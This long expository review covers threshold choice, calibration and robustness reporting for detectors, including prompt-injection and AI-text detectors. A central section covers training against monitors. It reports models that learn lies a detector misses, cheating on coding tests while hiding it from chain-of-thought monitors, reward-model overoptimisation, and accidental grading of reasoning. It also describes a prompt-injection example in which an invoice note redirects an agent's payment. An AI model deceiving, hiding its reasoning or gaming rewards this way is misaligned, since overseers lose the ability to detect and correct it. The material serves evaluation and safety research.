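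Vinaykumar and Kamasani give two reasons for not refitting the threshold. A search team commits to one threshold before a flight, so a refitted result describes a best case that the team cannot achieve. Refitting could also make a detector look robust when the evaluator had merely adjusted its threshold more aggressively. With thresholds frozen, one detector's false alarms on a set of 862 images rose from 33 to 655 under the strongest glare on water, and the share of people it found fell from 88% to 63%.

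A frozen threshold can exaggerate a failure if the detector's scores have only shifted, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani also report mean average precision, which covers all thresholds. In the darkest condition, none of their three detectors found anyone in either set of images at the frozen threshold. Mean average precision was at most 0.010, so no other threshold would have helped much.

Their rule picks the threshold with the highest F1, which depends on how common targets are in the validation data. For the invented detector, this threshold gives a false-positive rate of about 7% if half the validation items are targets, and about 2% if a tenth are. So an operator who wants a particular false-positive rate has to set it directly.

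For detectors that produce a raw score s, Li and colleagues fit a logistic curve on labelled texts,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β)),

which turns the score into a probability that the text is machine-written.

Some of their frozen thresholds were useless even on unaltered text. The detector NPR had an AUROC of 0.80, but its accuracy of 50% and F1 of 66.7% are what a detector would get by flagging every text. TOCSIN had an AUROC of 0.95, but its accuracy of 59% and F1 of 70.5% imply that it flagged about 98% of machine-written texts and 80% of human ones. Attacks on machine-written text can hardly succeed against a detector that flags everything, so NPR could look perfectly robust at its frozen threshold. The procedure above starts from an agreed false-positive rate to avoid this problem.

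Qian and colleagues come closest to that procedure. In their main comparison, a monitor may raise an alarm on at most 1% of streams from a single known method and at most 5% of streams that switch between known methods. They fix these limits in advance, choose the lowest threshold that meets both on validation streams, and only then test on a held-out method. Their monitor detected 46% of switches to an unseen method, while a rival that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 65%. Both had to meet the same limits, so the rival's higher detection rate was not due to a laxer threshold.

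The monitor raises an alarm only after its evidence has stayed above the threshold for three steps in a row. This rule removes many chance alarms, so a lower threshold can meet the same limits. In a separate comparison on shorter streams, it increased detection from 38% to 47%. The developers chose three steps using only known methods, so the gain did not come from tuning on the held-out methods.

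After freezing the monitor, Qian and colleagues examined why it missed some methods. The monitor's detection rate for a method correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the distance between that method's prompts and those of the most similar known method. They describe such measurements as "not used for tuning", so the measurements remain diagnostics. They also warn that meeting the limits on validation streams does not guarantee the same alarm rates later.

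### The cost in hindsight

Results at a refitted threshold can still be useful alongside results at the frozen one. Speaker-recognition researchers have long compared the two. Their systems decide whether a recording contains a particular person's voice, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run evaluations of them since 1996. NIST (2024) lists the measurement of "system-calibrated performance" among its aims. An earlier plan by NIST, from 2018, measures performance by a cost that depends on the threshold θ:

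C(θ) = C_miss × P_target × P_miss(θ) + C_FA × (1 − P_target) × P_FA(θ).

P_miss is the miss rate, P_FA is the false-alarm rate, C_miss and C_FA are the costs of those errors, and P_target is the assumed share of targets.

In 2012, NIST began to require that every score be a log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the recording is if the person is speaking than if not. If these scores are accurate, the cheapest threshold follows from the costs alone:

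θ = log[C_FA(1 − P_target) / (C_miss × P_target)].

Researchers can find the threshold without test data. They can then compare the actual cost at that threshold with the minimum cost, which is the lowest that any threshold would have achieved on the test data.

Suppose a tenth of the items the invented detector sees are targets, and both kinds of error cost 1. The cost is then the share of items the detector gets wrong.

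| Condition | Actual cost at 2.33 | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Severe alteration of targets | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| An edit that adds 2 to every score | 0.334 | 0.034 |

Severe alteration roughly triples both the actual and the minimum cost. No threshold would help much, because the altered targets score too much like benign items. A detector that flagged nothing would also have a cost of 0.100. The edit that adds 2 to every score raises the actual cost tenfold without changing the minimum, because only the threshold is in the wrong place. A developer would have to improve the detector to fix the first problem, but could fix the second by undoing the edit before scoring.

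The minimum cost is misleading on its own. The *Evaluation Plan* for TidyVoice, a 2026 speaker-recognition challenge, ranks systems by equal error rate and then by minimum cost, both of which use thresholds chosen after the test results are known. A system could therefore rank first even if its developers did not know where to set the threshold. The plan reduces this risk somewhat by also calculating results over all recordings together, which requires one threshold for every type of comparison.

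### Good ranking, poor detection

When the false-positive limit is strict, a prompt-injection detector often performs poorly even with a threshold chosen in hindsight. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on prompts from the same sources and on three sets from new sources. The table compares a simple model based on word frequencies with DeBERTa, a neural language model, averaged over three training runs.

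| Test prompts | Word frequencies: AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | DeBERTa: AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources | 0.90 | 28% | 0.99 | 74% |
| New harmful requests | 0.67 | 11% | 0.85 | 34% |
| Injections, with suspicious-looking benign prompts | 0.92 | 23% | 0.88 | 35% |
| Injections, with ordinary benign prompts | 0.74 | 4% | 0.82 | 10% |

On the last set, DeBERTa ranks a random attack above a random benign prompt 82% of the time (an AUROC of 0.82), yet detects only a tenth of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. This set has 1,993 benign prompts, so the false-positive rate is reasonably precise. The result on the set from the same sources is less reliable, because that set has only 40 benign prompts and a single false positive gives a rate of 2.5%. On the third set, the word-frequency detector has the higher AUROC and DeBERTa has the higher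 detection rate, but DeBERTa's rate varied widely between runs.

Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the detectors fail at strict limits mainly because of poor calibration, meaning that their scores do not work well as probabilities. They acknowledge that they ran no calibration study, and poor calibration is unlikely to explain the figures in the table. They chose a main threshold on validation prompts and froze it, but they read the detection rates at 1% from each test set's own results, so those rates already use the best threshold for each set. Recalibrating the scores would change their values but not their order, so the rates would stay the same. More likely, some benign prompts score higher than most attacks.

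They also chose their frozen threshold on an unusual mixture of 108 attacks and 41 benign prompts, maximising macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts. Attacks are rare in most applications, so a threshold that suits this mixture may produce too many false positives. A sample of 41 benign prompts is also too small to set a 1% limit on false positives. Even a threshold just above all 41 of their scores would flag about 2.4% of new benign prompts on average.

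### Probability calibration under attack

Many detectors report a probability instead of an arbitrary score, and operators may read a low probability as reassurance. If a detector is well calibrated, then, for example, 20% of the items given a probability of 0.2 are targets. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group items with similar probabilities, take the absolute difference between the average probability and the share of targets in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size.

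Biswas calculated this error for Prompt Guard 2, a detector released by Meta, on 60 harmful instructions hidden in documents and 778 harmless documents. The error was only 0.062 overall, but 0.907 on the 60 attacks alone. When every item is an attack, the error equals the average distance between the detector's probability and 1, so the detector gave these attacks an average probability of about 9%.

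The pooled figure is low because attacks make up only 7% of the items. A program that gave every document a probability of zero would have a pooled error of 60/838, or 0.072, only slightly worse than Prompt Guard 2's. If attacks were 1% of the items, its error would be 0.01. A pooled calibration error can therefore look excellent even if the detector recognises no attacks.

The error on attacks alone can be high even for a perfectly calibrated detector, so it is not a calibration error in the usual sense. A detector that gave every document a probability of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated on this mixture, since 7.2% of the documents are attacks, but its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. The high figure means that attacks received low probabilities. This may be because the detector is badly calibrated or because it cannot tell attacks from harmless documents.

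A detector can give attacks low probabilities and still catch them if the threshold is low enough. Biswas set the threshold for Prompt Guard 2 at 0.004, the value that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts. At that threshold it caught 78% of the hidden instructions but also flagged 15% of harmless documents. An operator who used the natural-looking threshold of 0.5 would have caught at most 19% of the hidden instructions, given their average probability of 9%. Calibration matters most to operators who use the probabilities directly, for instance to decide which documents a person should review.

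Biswas also found that when the detectors missed an attack, the average probability they assigned to its being harmless was between 0.99 and 1.00. Biswas notes that the thresholds partly guarantee this result. With a threshold of 0.004, a detector misses an attack only if it puts the probability of an attack below 0.004, and therefore the probability that the input is harmless above 0.996.

Another of Biswas's tests used a general-purpose language model as the detector. The detector had an AUROC of 0.909 on hidden instructions that change how a model responds, such as an order to answer in emoji, but it missed 80.5% of them at the frozen threshold. Biswas concludes that only the threshold was wrong, but the AUROC is not enough to show this. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, a detector with this AUROC would still miss about two-thirds of the attacks at a false-positive rate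 of 1%. A better threshold would probably help, but the detector could still miss many of the attacks.

This is a single-author preprint, and all its hidden instructions come from one collection. Its comparison of pooled and attack-only errors is still a useful warning, because the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare targets.

### When the benign data are unrealistic

Critics of frozen thresholds can point out that a threshold set on clean, convenient data may fail as soon as it is used. For example, ProtectAI-v2's false-positive rate rose from 1% on ordinary prompts to 40% on documents. Keeping that threshold in a system that reads documents would make no sense.

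The objection is sound, but it supports setting the threshold on better data. If operators expect documents, or essays that have been through a grammar checker, they should include such items when they set the threshold. They can then run the robustness tests on conditions they left out. Realistic benign items are often harder to classify, though, so the threshold has to rise.

Suppose a tenth of the human essays in the invented example go through the edit that adds 2 to every score. At a threshold of 2.33, the overall false-positive rate is 4.6%. The operator has to raise the threshold to about 3.31 to bring that rate back to 1%, which reduces detection of unaltered machine-written essays from 75% to 38%. At the higher threshold, the detector still flags almost 10% of the edited human essays but only 0.05% of the others, so nearly all the false accusations fall on writers who used the edit.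 Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% for those writers too would require a threshold of 4.33, at which the detector catches only 9% of unaltered machine-written essays. The operator would do better to undo the edit before scoring or look for another detector.

Biswas's results include a similar trade-off. ProtectAI-v2 caught 45% of ordinary injection attacks when its threshold was set on ordinary benign prompts, 17% when it was set on harmless documents, and 5% when it was set on benign prompts containing suspicious words. Each threshold allowed 1% false positives on the data used to set it. An operator therefore has to estimate what the benign items will look like in use. Setting the threshold on only the hardest ones may lose most of the detection in order to prevent false positives that few users would trigger.

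Using realistic conditions in development also leaves fewer for testing, and the remaining ones may be too similar to those already used. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their drone detectors on moderately darkened images and kept the darkest level for the test. At that level, the detectors found nobody before retraining and between 6% and 19% of people afterwards. But an artificial condition that developers hold out can still be much easier than the real one. On real night photographs, one of the retrained detectors found 4 of 759 people, compared with 2 before retraining.

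Thresholds do need resetting sometimes. Retraining a detector changes its scores. After retraining their detectors, Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose new thresholds on clear images by the original rule and repeated all 28 conditions. An operator may also decide that false positives matter more or less than before, or find that benign items have changed. For example, a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign items should flag about ten in a check of 1,000 new ones. It would flag twenty or more by chance only about once in 300 checks, so an operator could decide in advance to reset the threshold if that happens.

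Qian and colleagues suggest treating an alarm from their monitor as a possible cue to recalibrate. The new threshold should come from newly collected items, not only from those that raised the alarm, because the alarm selects unusual items. To add a newly detected attack method to a system that predicts whether jailbreaks will succeed, Qian and colleagues require examples gathered after the alarm, though they have not yet tested this step. A disappointing robustness result alone does not justify resetting the threshold, but it may lead the operator to collect more realistic benign items. If those items justify a new threshold, the earlier robustness results no longer describe the detector in use, and the operator has to run the tests again.

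## When a detector's verdict becomes a training target

A frozen threshold keeps the detector fixed during a test, but the items can still change in response to the detector. Suppose the university in the invented example accepts only essays that score below 2.33. Of the 100 machine-written essays, 25 pass, along with 891 of the 900 human ones, so machine-written essays make up less than 3% of those accepted. Suppose the students whose machine-written essays failed can then revise them until they pass. All 100 are accepted, and machine-written essays make up 10% of those accepted, the same share as before any screening. The detector would still catch 75% of the machine-written essays in the original test, because nobody revised those essays against it.

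Training resembles the second case because it changes a candidate step by step in whatever direction makes it pass, whereas selection picks among candidates that exist for other reasons. *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* (Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) showed that detectors which score well on fixed tests can fail once someone optimises a language model against them.

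### An alignment test used in two ways

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a 2025 example by Matt MacDermott that quantifies the difference. Developers have a list of ideas for training an AI system, and only 10% of the resulting systems are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Developers who discard each failure and try another idea would need between five and six attempts on average to get a pass.

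They could instead penalise failure during training. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned system that fails the test closely resembles one that passes, which makes the test easy to get around. If training alters each failing system just enough to pass, all 1,000 pass and 100 of them are aligned, so the probability that a system is aligned stays at 10%.

Bayes' rule covers both cases:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

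Selection raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, but training leaves them at 1:9 because everything passes, so the ratio on the right falls to 1.

Selecting systems that pass a weak test does little to ensure that they are aligned. If only 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds that a system is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. MacDermott accepts this limit. Passing five such tests would raise the probability to 24%, but only if the tests' errors were independent.

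The 50% figure also assumes that each idea has an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that the ideas all share one approach, which has an even chance of working. If it works, 20% of the ideas produce aligned systems, and if it doesn't, none do. The overall share of ideas that produce aligned systems is still 10%. Developers who keep trying until something passes will end up with an aligned system 69% of the time if the approach works and never if it doesn't, which averages 35%. They should treat a long run of failures as evidence that the approach is bad.

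Training on a test may also make more of the systems aligned in the first place. In MacDermott's example, it would have to raise the share of aligned systems from 10% to more than 50% to do better than selection. Whether that is realistic depends on the test and on how early in training developers apply it.

Nanda points out in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that developers already train on many imperfect measures of good behaviour. For example, the usual methods reward a model for answers that a human or an AI judge likes. Developers therefore have to decide which measures to train on and which to hold back.

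Suppose that 10% of attempts produce an aligned system, and that two tests, A and B, each pass 90% of aligned and 10% of misaligned systems, with independent errors. Developers who use both tests only for selection end up with an aligned system 90% of the time, but need about eleven attempts. Now suppose that training on A raises the aligned share to 30% and makes A useless as a test, without affecting B. Selecting with B then yields an aligned system 79% of the time, after about three attempts. This second plan may be better if each attempt is very expensive, but it fails if what lets a misaligned system pass A also tends to let it pass B. Training on both tests would leave no way to tell the remaining misaligned systems from the aligned ones.

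### Reward-model overoptimisation

The best-known measurements of this effect come from reward models. A reward model predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and developers train language models to produce responses that it scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far this training can go before the responses get worse.

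Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the language model's parameters to make highly rewarded responses more likely, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

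They measured how far the responses had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would see no reason to stop.

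For the same KL divergence, best-of-n both improves and damages the gold score faster than reinforcement learning does. Training is still the stronger pressure, because the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, grows very slowly with the number of responses. Going from 1,000 responses to 60,000 only raises it from 5.9 to 10.0. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score would peak at about 150 responses, and the gain would disappear only at about 24 million. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last one, and the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a developer can reach the harmful range much more easily.

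Gao and colleagues note that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score before that score declined. Training is more dangerous mainly because it can continue for so long.

Normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline, because it would shrink the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the damage, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The best-of-n formula, chosen using results with up to 1,000 responses, also predicted the results they later measured with 60,000.

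Gao and colleagues calculated that if developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and retrain the proxy on fresh judgements for each, the final gold score under reinforcement learning rises by βd log k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, which they did not test. Their experiments used GPT-3 models, which they considered too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn against extrapolating to stronger systems.

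### Training with lie detectors

More recent experiments replace the general reward model with one that depends on a detector's verdicts. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) asked whether a model trained this way becomes honest or learns to lie undetected. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened.

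Their detector is a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a response. They trained the detector on 5% of the examples. For the rest, they simulated labellers who like a lie unless the detector exposes it. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. The probability that a labeller prefers the truthful answer is

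e^(R_truth) / (e^(R_truth) + e^(R_lie)).

Labellers therefore choose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as about 5%, which does not follow from these rewards. The best strategy is still to lie whenever the detector will miss the lie, so any resulting honesty must come from how the training works.

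The detection rate during labelling was the first of three factors that decided the outcome. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own responses, the trained model lied in 8% of its responses when the detection rate was 95%, and in 93% when it was 57%. The change was abrupt and came at a detection rate of roughly 70% to 75%.

That tipping point is surprisingly high. If a detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, which is more than the truth earns only when t is below one third. At a detection rate of 70%, the average lie earns less than the truth, yet the models lied most of the time. They had evidently learned to tell lies that the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave confirmed that these lies almost always got past the detector used in training. They had measured the detection rate beforehand, on lies that had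 not been optimised to evade the detector.

The second factor was how much the training let the model explore. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses, gave deception rates below 25% at realistic detection rates. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the model lied in 15% of its responses. A model that copied the labellers' preferences would have lied about a fifth of the time, so DPO seems to have learned how often labellers prefer lies, but not which lies escape detection.

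The third factor was how strongly the training penalised KL divergence from an honest starting model. At a detection rate of about 70%, GRPO produced honest models when this penalty was strong and models that lied about 90% of the time when it was weak. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they suspected that other settings might change this. In the lie-detector experiments, stopping near the start was still useful because the starting model was honest.

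The choice of threshold can therefore decide what kind of model training produces. When Cundy and Gleave aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector caught about 68% of lies, and when they aimed for 1%, it caught about 91%. A developer who chose the stricter limit to save reviewers' time would have moved the detector to the wrong side of the tipping point. Cundy and Gleave set these thresholds on about 300 validation examples, too few to estimate a rate of 0.1% accurately.

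Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, training methods that explore little, a strong KL penalty and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. They used one dataset, simulated labellers, and models with at most 8 billion parameters that had already learned to be fairly honest. The deception rate showed no clear trend with model size. Lies may be easier to detect in larger models, but these models may need fewer undetected lies to learn from. Developers of leading models may also be unwilling to use such a strong KL penalty.

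Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) later extended the result to cheating that arises without any reward for lying itself. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, they trained models on programming tasks in which a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. Some models learned to evade the detector, but a strong KL penalty combined with a heavy penalty for detected deception could produce honest ones. The models' internal representations also drifted during reinforcement learning, whether or not the detector influenced the reward. A detector that reads activations can therefore become unreliable even if developers never train against it, so they need to check it again after training. Cundy and Gleave are two of the four authors, so the study is not an independent replication.

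### The debate over training on a model's reasoning

A monitor can search a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written reasoning steps) for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the advantage may be fragile under different training procedures. In 2026, safety researchers were still arguing about whether developers should ever train on such a monitor's verdicts.

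The case against training on a detector's verdict goes back at least to 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on the tools that reveal a model's reasoning "the most forbidden technique". Much of the evidence comes from an experiment at OpenAI by Baker and colleagues that penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning on programming tasks. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the model went on cheating, but its reasoning no longer made this obvious.

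Josh Levy objects that the monitor in that experiment could read the model's reasoning but not its actions. A monitor that saw both might have made honest work the easier option. An experiment at Anthropic gives this idea some support. Researchers rewarded a model for planting hidden flaws in code. Reasoning helped the model get past either of two monitors alone, but not both together. The experiment tested one older model, and two monitors may share weaknesses that a stronger model would find.

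Nanda suggests that the outcome might vary because training tends to take the easiest route to a high reward. If defeating the detector is the only route, the detector has to be extremely robust, but if good behaviour also earns a high reward, the detector only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. This fits the results with lie detectors, where a more accurate detector and a stronger pull towards an honest model both made honesty the easier route.

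Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict, before training, whether a reward will make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the reasoning, which may support each other, be unrelated, or conflict. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made the reasoning less useful to a monitor. A reward for passing tests by any means conflicts with a penalty for reasoning about cheating, because a model can get the reward and avoid the penalty by hiding its reasoning. A reward for readable reasoning probably conflicts with very little. If this framework holds up, the effect of training against a monitor depends on what the monitor penalises, and a blanket ban would rule out some harmless training.

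Bronson Schoen's objection to Nanda is that training on a model's internals leaves developers with no other way to check the model. Developers who train on its behaviour can still check its reasoning, and those who train on its reasoning can still examine its internals. If they train on the internals as well, good results may only mean that the detector has stopped working. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place.

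Nanda replies that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and one may still work when another fails. He expects that developers who train against a fixed detector could probably build a new one afterwards that works. He worries more about retraining the detector every few steps, since this could gradually make the model hard to examine by any similar method. By contrast, Gao and colleagues expected regular retraining to help with reward models. Retraining a reward model keeps the training signal accurate, but developers also need an independent check on the result. Nanda presents his predictions as guesses that need testing, and says he does not yet trust any existing lie detector.

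Others doubt that training against detectors can work in the long run. Steven Byrnes argues that strong optimisation against a fixed judge will eventually exploit the judge's mistakes, and that weak optimisation will not stop a continually learning system from drifting away from good behaviour. John Wentworth objects even to training on human approval of outputs, because it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. He would rather learn enough about a model's internals to write the intended goal into them directly, which nobody can yet do. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some varied and accurate detectors while keeping others out of training, and advises developers not to deploy a system they catch scheming.

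Companies can also train on a monitor's evidence by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models. Redwood concludes that clean-looking reasoning from these models is weaker evidence of good intentions, but adds that Anthropic did not rely heavily on such evidence in its risk report.

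OpenAI made a similar mistake and investigated the effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* finds the investigation mostly reassuring and says it removed about 80% of the additional concern about deploying the models. But a small effect could have escaped notice. The affected grader scored 1.5% of one model's training episodes. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and lost reward only then, the pressure would have affected 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher.) Training runs are so large that even this might teach a model to stop mentioning the goal without changing a general measure of how easy its reasoning is to monitor. The review estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident suppressed this kind of evidence.

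Developers can look for such errors before they train a model. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. This would almost certainly reveal an error that affects 8% of episodes, but would have only about a 1% chance of catching one that affects 0.01%, roughly the upper limit on the share of episodes affected in an earlier incident at Anthropic. To find rare errors, developers can automatically change only the reasoning in many training examples and check whether the reward changes.

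## How to report robustness without a single score

Without an aggregate score, readers need separate results that are still easy to take in. Two curves for each condition can provide them if the threshold stays frozen throughout. One gives the detection rate on altered targets at each severity, and the other gives the false-positive rate on benign items that went through the same alteration at the same setting. With S as the detector's score and θ as the frozen threshold, the curves for condition c are

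D_c(s) = P(S > θ) for targets altered at severity s

F_c(s) = P(S > θ) for benign items altered at severity s.

At severity zero, the curves for every condition start from the detector's rates on unaltered items.

Suppose the invented detector faces two conditions, paraphrasing and a grammar checker. Mild paraphrasing lowers the targets' average score by 1 and severe paraphrasing lowers it by 2, as before, and neither changes the scores of human essays. Light use of the grammar checker raises the score of every document, human or machine-written, by 1, and heavy use raises it by 2.

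| Condition | Severity | Targets caught | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 1% |
| Paraphrasing | Mild | 37% | 1% |
| Paraphrasing | Severe | 9% | 1% |
| Grammar checker | Light | 95% | 9% |
| Grammar checker | Heavy | 99.6% | 37% |

The mean detection rate over the four altered rows is 60%, but none of the four rates is within 20 points of that. Without the grammar checker, the mean would be 23%, so including the condition that most harms honest writers makes the detector look much more robust.

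Unlike the mean, the table shows a university that paraphrasing hides machine-written essays and that grammar checkers lead to false accusations. The university might then stop using the detector in courses that allow grammar checkers, and it would know not to treat an unflagged essay as proof of honest work.

### Choosing a severity scale

Vinaykumar and Kamasani credit ImageNet-C, an image-recognition benchmark, with establishing testing at graded severities. In their own drone-image tests, they tie almost every severity scale to something measurable in the images. Their three levels of darkness, for example, are losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops of exposure, where each stop halves the light. A search team can compare those figures with the light on its own flights, but could not do the same with labels such as "mild" and "severe".

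A measured scale orders the severities within one condition, but two conditions with the same measured severity may not be equally hard. At the highest severity, smoke and dust reduced image contrast to almost the same level, yet one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

The same setting can also be much harder in one dataset than in another. In the heaviest rain, the three detectors found 78% to 86% of people in one set of images and at most 6% in the other. Vinaykumar and Kamasani had scaled the rain streaks and blur to the image size, so in the larger images both were several times longer relative to the people. They therefore recommend reporting the image size and typical target size beside such results.

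Sometimes the type of alteration changes from one level to the next. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the robot benchmark, one condition removes readings of the robot's own position. The mildest level replaces a tenth of them with the previous reading, while the next replaces half of them with zero. If performance drops from the first level to the second, either the larger share of replaced readings or the switch to zeros could be responsible.

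Evaluators comparing detectors should measure severity from the items themselves, not from the detectors' scores. Shill and Nandi's score-based scale is useful for understanding a single detector. But if a detector's scores hardly changed under heavy paraphrasing, that scale would record the paraphrasing as light, and the curve would not show the detector's robustness.

### An order of reporting from robot control

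*LIBERO-MOR* covers robot control, not detection, but it recommends an order of reporting that also suits detectors:

1. Report success with and without disturbances under the same procedure.
2. Add the ratio of the two, and keep the undisturbed rate beside it.
3. Look at the results for each group of conditions and each single condition before deciding what to fix.
4. Examine how performance changes with severity.

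Two of the robot models show why the first two steps belong together. Under disturbance, AVA-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 50%, and UniVLA's fell from 79% to 40%. They look about equally robust by the share of ordinary success they kept (52% and 50%), even though AVA-VLA succeeded more often both with and without disturbance.

Models with similar overall scores can have different weaknesses, which are visible only in the results for each condition. OpenVLA-OFT kept 53% of its ordinary success overall, close to UniVLA's 50%. When the instructions included irrelevant clauses, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.4% of its success, while UniVLA did much better. UniVLA did worst under motion blur, where it kept 2.3%. Someone choosing between them needs to know whether the robot will face confusing instructions or blurred camera images.

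Severity curves show whether a condition has a safe range. OpenVLA-OFT failed almost completely with a single irrelevant clause, so there is no safe number of irrelevant clauses to set as a limit. Delays in carrying out commands hurt all seven models more gradually, and the models still kept between 16% and 45% of their success at the longest delay, so an operator could reasonably set a limit on delay.

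### The full protocol

A complete report needs more than the curves. Each step below prevents a particular failure.

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Declare conditions, severities, rules for valid items and pass marks before testing | Choosing whichever favour a detector once the results are in |
| Freeze the threshold | Gaining detection by accepting more false positives |
| Alter benign items as well as targets | Mistaking a general rise in scores for better detection |
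| Put the unaltered rate beside every drop or ratio | Favouring a detector that had little to lose |
| Give a confidence interval for every rate | Treating noise as a real difference |
| State how many variants and random seeds the team tried | Presenting the luckiest run as typical |
| Hold back some conditions | Mistaking tuning to the test for general robustness |
| Replace a held-out condition once it has guided development | Treating a familiar test as a new one |

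The rule for valid items is easy to overlook. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) show how much it can matter in tests of AI agents that use software tools. In one kind of task, an agent has to pay an invoice. Adding a hostile note to the invoice with an instruction to pay someone else makes a valid test, because the correct payee is still the same. Replacing the payee in the invoice changes the task, so the agent's behaviour is no longer evidence about the original task.

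Shahriyar and colleagues scored the same stored runs under different rules. When they counted any well-formed altered item whose text was similar enough to the original, attacks on the language model Mistral succeeded in all 64 tasks. When they counted only valid attacks, attacks succeeded in 26. Anyone free to choose the rule after the runs could have reported either result. The gap is partly due to the experiment's design, since the researchers deliberately included items that changed the task. The same question of what counts as a valid attack arises for text detectors when a student rewrites a machine-written essay so thoroughly that it may no longer be something the detector is meant to flag.

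Confidence intervals should allow for items that resemble each other. Vinaykumar and Kamasani computed theirs by repeatedly resampling whole images, since people in one image share its lighting. This method fails when a detector finds nobody, because every resample gives zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The rule of three, a common approximation, gives an upper limit of 3/n when there are no successes in n trials. For the darkest condition in their larger test set, with 1,097 people, that limit is about 0.3%.

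These intervals also leave out differences between training runs. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained one detector with three random seeds, and the three versions found 18%, 20% and 23% of people in the mildest darkness. The intervals for the lowest and highest results barely overlap (16% to 21% and 21% to 27%). In the darkest condition, all three versions found nobody, so the choice of seed made no difference there.

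After any attempt to fix a weakness, the evaluator should retest every condition, not only the one the developers worked on. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on darkened images, which also changed detection rates in the 24 conditions unrelated to darkness. Across those conditions, one detector's rate rose by an average of 3.7 points, while another's fell by an average of 4.3 points, with drops of more than 3 points in 17 of them. The study is a small preprint by two authors at a high school, and the retraining covered only one of the two datasets, but the side effects are large enough to justify a full retest.

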